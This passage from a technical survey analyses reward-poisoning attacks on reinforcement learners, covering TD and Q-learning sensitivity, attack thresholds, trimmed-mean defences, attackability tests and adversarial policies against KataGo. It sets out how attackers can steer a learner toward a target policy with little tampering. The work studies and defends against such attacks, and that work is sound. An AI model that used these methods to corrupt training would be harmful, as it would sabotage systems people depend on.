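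But an unstable learner magnifies every disturbance, including ordinary noise. If noise has already moved w to 1, a later push of −0.001 just makes w grow from 0.999 instead. Attackers can easily make learning more erratic, but to get a particular outcome they have to act early or overpower the noise. The growth may not affect the policy, since the same error in every action's estimated value leaves the greedy choice unchanged.

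Sensitivity also rises before a learner becomes unstable. In the same example, with estimates w and 2w and γ = 0.9, suppose every update at the first state includes a false reward of ε. In a table, this would change the first estimate by ε and leave the second at 0. With the shared parameter, the average update is zero at

w = pε/(4 − 4.8p)

where p is the share of updates that take place at the first state. The last column refers to GTD2, the gradient method that converges for linear approximators even off-policy.

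| Share of updates at first state | Fixed point of w | TD learning | GTD2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (on-policy) | 0.31ε | Converges | Converges |
| 80% | 5ε | Converges | Converges |
| 83% | 52ε | Converges | Converges |
| 84% | −26ε | Diverges | Converges |

GTD2 has the same fixed point as TD learning, so it is just as sensitive to the false reward. At 84%, it converges to an estimate 26 times as large as the false reward and with the opposite sign. The convergence guarantee means the estimate can't grow without limit, but it doesn't prevent an error this large.

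On-policy data do limit the effect of manipulation. In *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning*, Huang and Zhu (2020) study learners that minimise costs instead of maximising rewards. For on-policy TD(λ) with a linear approximator, they prove that false costs change the final estimates by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the change in the costs, with both changes measured as root mean squares over the states the policy visits. They conclude that λ doesn't affect robustness, but the errors could still vary with λ even though the upper bound is the same. In their test, a three-parameter approximator learned the values of a random walk over 20 states with γ = 0.9. Raising the cost of one state from 1 to 20 distorted the estimates for many others. The theorem allows a root-mean-square change of about 42 here, compared with an average true value of 55, so the bound doesn't rule out large errors.

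A learner whose parameters stay bounded can be sensitive in another way if it has several resting points. Even if every run converges, a small push at the right moment can determine the policy. For example, gradient descent on (w² − 1)² has resting points at 1 and −1. If w is −0.01, a single push of 0.02 sends it to 1 instead of −1, and it stays there after the attack ends. The same push has no lasting effect once w is close to −1.

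Young and Sutton's problem with two fixed points behaves similarly, though it requires a larger change in reward. The learner follows the better path and earns a reward of 3 on leaving state C. If that reward appears to be −0.5 during a single round of fitting, the learner switches to the worse path. It then stays on that path under the true rewards and loses 2 per episode.

Tabular Q-learning has only one fixed point for a given set of rewards. Once the false rewards stop, its estimates return to Q\* under the usual conditions on exploration and step sizes, but this can be slow. With step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the estimate of an immediate reward is a plain average, so if the first 1,000 rewards are all too high by 1, the estimate is still too high by 0.1 after 10,000 rewards.

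### From changed values to a changed policy

For tabular Q-learning, Huang and Zhu assume that an attacker falsifies the cost of each state and action in the same way every time. To the learner, this is just a different problem, so the usual proof applies and the estimates converge to the optimal values for the false costs. Their "No Butterfly Effect" theorem shows that these differ from the true optimal values by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest change in any cost.

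The policy has no such protection. Huang and Zhu show that for any two policies, there are Q-functions arbitrarily close together that produce them, and conclude that a small change in Q may produce any change of policy. This requires the competing actions to be nearly tied. For a given Q\* without ties, there is a safe distance. Let D be the largest change in any entry of Q\* that is needed, at a minimum, to make the attacker's target policy greedy. The attacker can't induce that policy if every cost changes by less than

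(1 − γ)D

Suppose a single state has two actions that both lead back to it, with costs of 1 and 2, and γ = 0.9. The optimal policy always takes the lower-cost action, so its value is 10, and the other action's value is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. Changing each value by 0.5 produces a tie, so D is 0.5 and the guaranteed safe radius is 0.05. But because both actions lead to the same future, false costs change the optimal policy only if they make the second action's cost lower than the first's. This takes a change of more than 0.5 in at least one cost, so the bound is safe but ten times too cautious.

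The safe radius isn't always too cautious. Suppose the first action costs 1.0 and leads to a state that costs 1.0 per step forever, while the second costs 1.1 and leads to a state that costs 1.1 per step forever. The values are again 10 and 11, and the safe radius is again 0.05. Raising every cost on the first path by 0.05 and lowering every cost on the second by 0.05 is enough for a tie, because the changes add up separately along the two paths. This problem has the same values and discount factor as the previous one, but an attacker needs to change the costs by only a tenth as much.

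Most small changes in the rewards don't change the optimal policy. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives an example in which the reward is cx, where x is the agent's position. The agent should go right if c is positive and left if it is negative, so changing c affects the optimal policy only if c crosses 0.

Smoothing the policy removes the jump. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of language models, shows that with an entropy bonus the optimal policy is unique and its probabilities change by at most a constant times the change in reward. But the constant can be large. For SBEED's smoothed policy with λ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, changing every reward by 0.0001 can change each of two action values by 0.01. If the values move in opposite directions and cross, the two actions can swap probabilities, such as the 73% and 27% in the earlier example.

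### Small changes to every reward

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) considers a stronger attacker, who knows the environment, sees the learner's current estimates, and can add a different amount to each reward, up to a limit Δ. Under this attack, tabular Q-learning may never converge, but in the long run its estimates stay within Δ/(1 − γ) of Q\*. The proof compares the real run with two imaginary runs on the same transitions, one with every reward raised by Δ and one with every reward lowered by Δ. Both imaginary runs converge, and the real estimates always lie between theirs.

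If Δ is less than (1 − γ)/2 times the smallest gap between the best and second-best action values in any state, the learner eventually finds the optimal policy despite the poisoning, without any special defence. If Δ is more than (1 + γ)/2 times the largest gap that the attacker has to overcome, an attacker who falsifies the rewards in a fixed way is certain to succeed eventually.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate these thresholds with a corridor of five states. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, the right end gives a reward of 1, and the attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall at the left end. With γ = 0.9, an attack must fail if its limit is below 0.0069 and can succeed if its limit is above 0.132. When the same gap determines both thresholds, as it does here, the upper one is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the lower one, a factor of 19 for γ = 0.9 and 199 for γ = 0.99. The theory doesn't establish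 whether attacks in this wide range can succeed. In the experiments, attacks with a limit of 0.1 also succeeded, so the true boundary is below the upper threshold.

Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good and bad actions have clearly different values. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would make every gap ten times as large, but this helps only if the attacker's limit doesn't grow as well.

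Instability can reduce this margin. Suppose two actions have true values of 10 and 11, and each estimate fluctuates by up to 0.4 around its true value. The estimates can then come within 0.2 of each other, at which point an attacker can reverse the choice by shifting each one by slightly more than 0.1. If the estimates were exact, each shift would have to be slightly more than 0.5. However, the choice may reverse again at the next update, so the attacker can disrupt the policy more easily than control it.

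### Rare but large false rewards

The limits above don't apply if the attacker can change a few rewards by any amount. Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, prove that tabular Q-learning then still converges, but to a point that can be arbitrarily far from Q\*. In their example, one action earns 1 and another earns −1, and both lead to equally good futures. If 1% of the rewards for the better action are −199 instead of 1, its average reward becomes

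0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 199 = −1

Opposite changes to the other action's rewards raise their average to 1, so the learner settles on the worse action. Larger false rewards would move the values further. The convergence theorem still holds, because it applies to the rewards the learner receives, whether or not they are true.

Maity and Mitra's remedy is to replace each observed reward with a more robust estimate of the average reward for that state and action. The learner keeps all past rewards for each state and action and splits them into two halves. It uses one half to set lower and upper limits that exclude the most extreme values. In the other half, it moves any reward outside those limits to the nearest limit, then takes the average. This form of trimmed mean prevents a few huge values from dominating the estimate. A second safeguard caps the result, loosely while there are few data and more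 tightly later, so that the estimates can never become extremely large.

If the attacker changes a fraction ε of the rewards, the largest error in the final estimates has a part that fades roughly like 1/√T over T updates and a part that remains, which is proportional to

r̄√ε/(1 − γ)

where r̄ is the largest size of a true reward. (The abstract gives the remaining part as proportional to ε, but the theorem has √ε.) Halving it would require four times fewer false rewards. With ε = 1%, it is a tenth of the largest possible return, multiplied by an unspecified constant, so it can easily exceed the gap between two actions. The theorem also assumes that ε is known and below 1/16, and that the learner can sample every state and action at each update.

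If the learner knows that true rewards lie between −1 and 1, a simpler defence is to clip every reward to that range, as DQN usually does on Atari for other reasons. False rewards making up 1% of the data can then shift an average by at most 0.02, and in the example above the better action still appears to earn 0.98. Maity and Mitra acknowledge that ignoring rewards beyond a known bound would be simpler than their method, but note that this isn't guaranteed to work when true rewards have no upper limit. They extend their method to such rewards, provided the variance is finite.

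Later papers have relaxed the assumption about sampling. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) covers a learner that learns from one continuous stream of experience and updates one state and action at a time, and reports that such data can increase the error from corruption. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) also allows false states, and reduces noise by updating the table only once per batch of data. When only rewards are false, the remaining error matches the theoretical minimum. These guarantees are for tables, so they don't carry over to neural networks.

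### Why a good learner can be cheap to steer

An attacker who wants a particular policy needs the learner to settle on it. Huang and Zhu note that such an attacker "promotes convergence". The fixed attack that Zhang and colleagues analyse also needs convergence, because it makes the target policy optimal and relies on Q-learning to find it.

Attacks that respond to the learner's current estimates can be much faster than fixed ones. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on corridors of 3 to 12 states, where the attacker could change each reward by up to 2. With the best fixed attack they found, the time the learner took to adopt the target policy grew roughly exponentially with the number of states, but with responsive attacks it grew only linearly. A responsive attacker has to predict how the next update will change the estimates. This is simple for a table with a known update rule, but presumably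 harder for a large network whose greedy actions change constantly.

Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, show that an attacker can succeed with very little tampering precisely because the learner is good. They study linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, and no-regret learners, whose average loss per episode relative to the best policy goes to zero. The attacker leaves the rewards of the target actions alone and makes all other actions look worse. Once the learner has found the policy that looks best, it rarely deviates from it, so the attacker rarely has to intervene.

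For example, suppose each deviation from the target policy adds 1 to the attack cost. If the number of deviations grows like the square root of the number of episodes, the total is about 140 over 20,000 episodes and 1,400 over two million. If the learner keeps deviating in 5% of episodes, the totals are 1,000 and 100,000. Holding an erratic learner to the target policy therefore has a higher attack cost, though the learner would also perform worse without an attack.

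Whether an attacker can succeed with little tampering depends on the task. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give an exact test, an optimisation problem that a standard solver can handle. The solver searches for false rewards that are linear in the features, match the true rewards of the target actions, and make those actions better than all others by the largest possible margin. If that margin is positive, the task is attackable. Otherwise they call it intrinsically robust, and the tampering needed to force the target policy on a standard learner grows at least in proportion to the number of episodes.

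To see how this robustness can arise, suppose a learner chooses between three actions, each with a single feature. The feature values are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the reward is proportional to the feature. The middle action's reward is always the average of the other two, so no false rewards of this form can make it the only best action. This protection comes partly from the learner's approximator. A table could store a high value for the middle action alone, so a tabular learner could be led to choose it. Proving robustness only requires one good learner that resists the attack, and the proof uses one whose value estimates are linear in the features.

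The experiments used learned linear representations of three control tasks, MountainCar, HalfCheetah and Pendulum. Because the representations varied between training runs, the same task could be attackable in one run and robust in another. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues collected 100 attackable cases and 100 robust ones, and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes.

| Task | Predicted attackable: attacker's goal reached | Predicted robust: attack failed |
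|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The test predicted most outcomes correctly, with more errors among the cases it classified as robust. It offers no guarantee for the original tasks, which aren't linear. The paper's learning curves also compare policies by the distance between their networks' weights, which can be large even when two policies act identically.

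### Attacks on finished policies

Reward poisoning has to happen during training, but other attacks exploit the policy after it has been trained. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) surveys both kinds. An attacker may exploit a trained policy by slightly altering a camera image so that the policy picks a different action. Suppose the optimal policy is to go right when x is positive and left when it is negative. If x is 0.005, a sensor error of −0.01 reverses the action, however well training has converged.

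In games with several players, an attacker doesn't need access to the policy's inputs. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave and colleagues (2020) trained an opponent against a fixed policy in contests between simulated robots. Some of these opponents won without playing well in any ordinary sense, by moving in ways that put the victim in situations it handled badly. In one contest, the opponent collapsed on the ground, after which the victim often fell over too. Xu and colleagues list this work under attacks at training time, but only the opponent was learning, since the victim's policy was fixed.

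In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, at settings where KataGo plays better than any human. The opponent lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by steering the game into rare positions that KataGo misjudged.

Convergence doesn't prevent such attacks, because an opponent can seek out states that rarely appear in the training data. A policy that has stopped changing may even be easier to exploit, because the opponent is also a reinforcement learner and the fixed policy is part of its environment. If the policy kept changing, the opponent would have to keep relearning.

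### The missing comparison

A brief search found no study that tests a convergent method and its unstable counterpart against the same attack. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that popular deep methods are vulnerable in practice. This doesn't show that instability is the cause, since tabular Q-learning is also vulnerable.

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) provides the closest comparison, testing several learners against the same set of attackers. In a small grid world, Q-learning earned an average reward of 266 per episode without an attack and between 249 and 281 with one. In a three-dimensional environment, PPO earned 123.5 without an attack and between 83.5 and 117.9 with one. Because the environments and the attackers' budgets differ, these figures don't show that Q-learning is more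 robust than PPO. The experiment also wasn't designed to isolate the effect of convergence.

QRC(λ) and Q(λ) would also be a suitable pair to compare here. One possible measure is the stability radius that *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) defines for a single update. Poisoning smaller than this radius can't change the updated policy by more than a chosen amount, and the paper shows that this limits how much the poisoning can lower the expected return. The radius doesn't capture how disturbances build up over a whole run, so an experiment would also have to compare the final policies.

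That comparison needs a baseline without an attack. If two clean runs with different seeds already choose different actions in 20% of states, a poisoned run that differs from a clean one in 22% shows almost no effect of the poisoning. The experiment should also record how often the learner adopts the attacker's target policy, separately from how much its return falls, because an unstable learner could lose more return than a convergent one while adopting the target policy less often.
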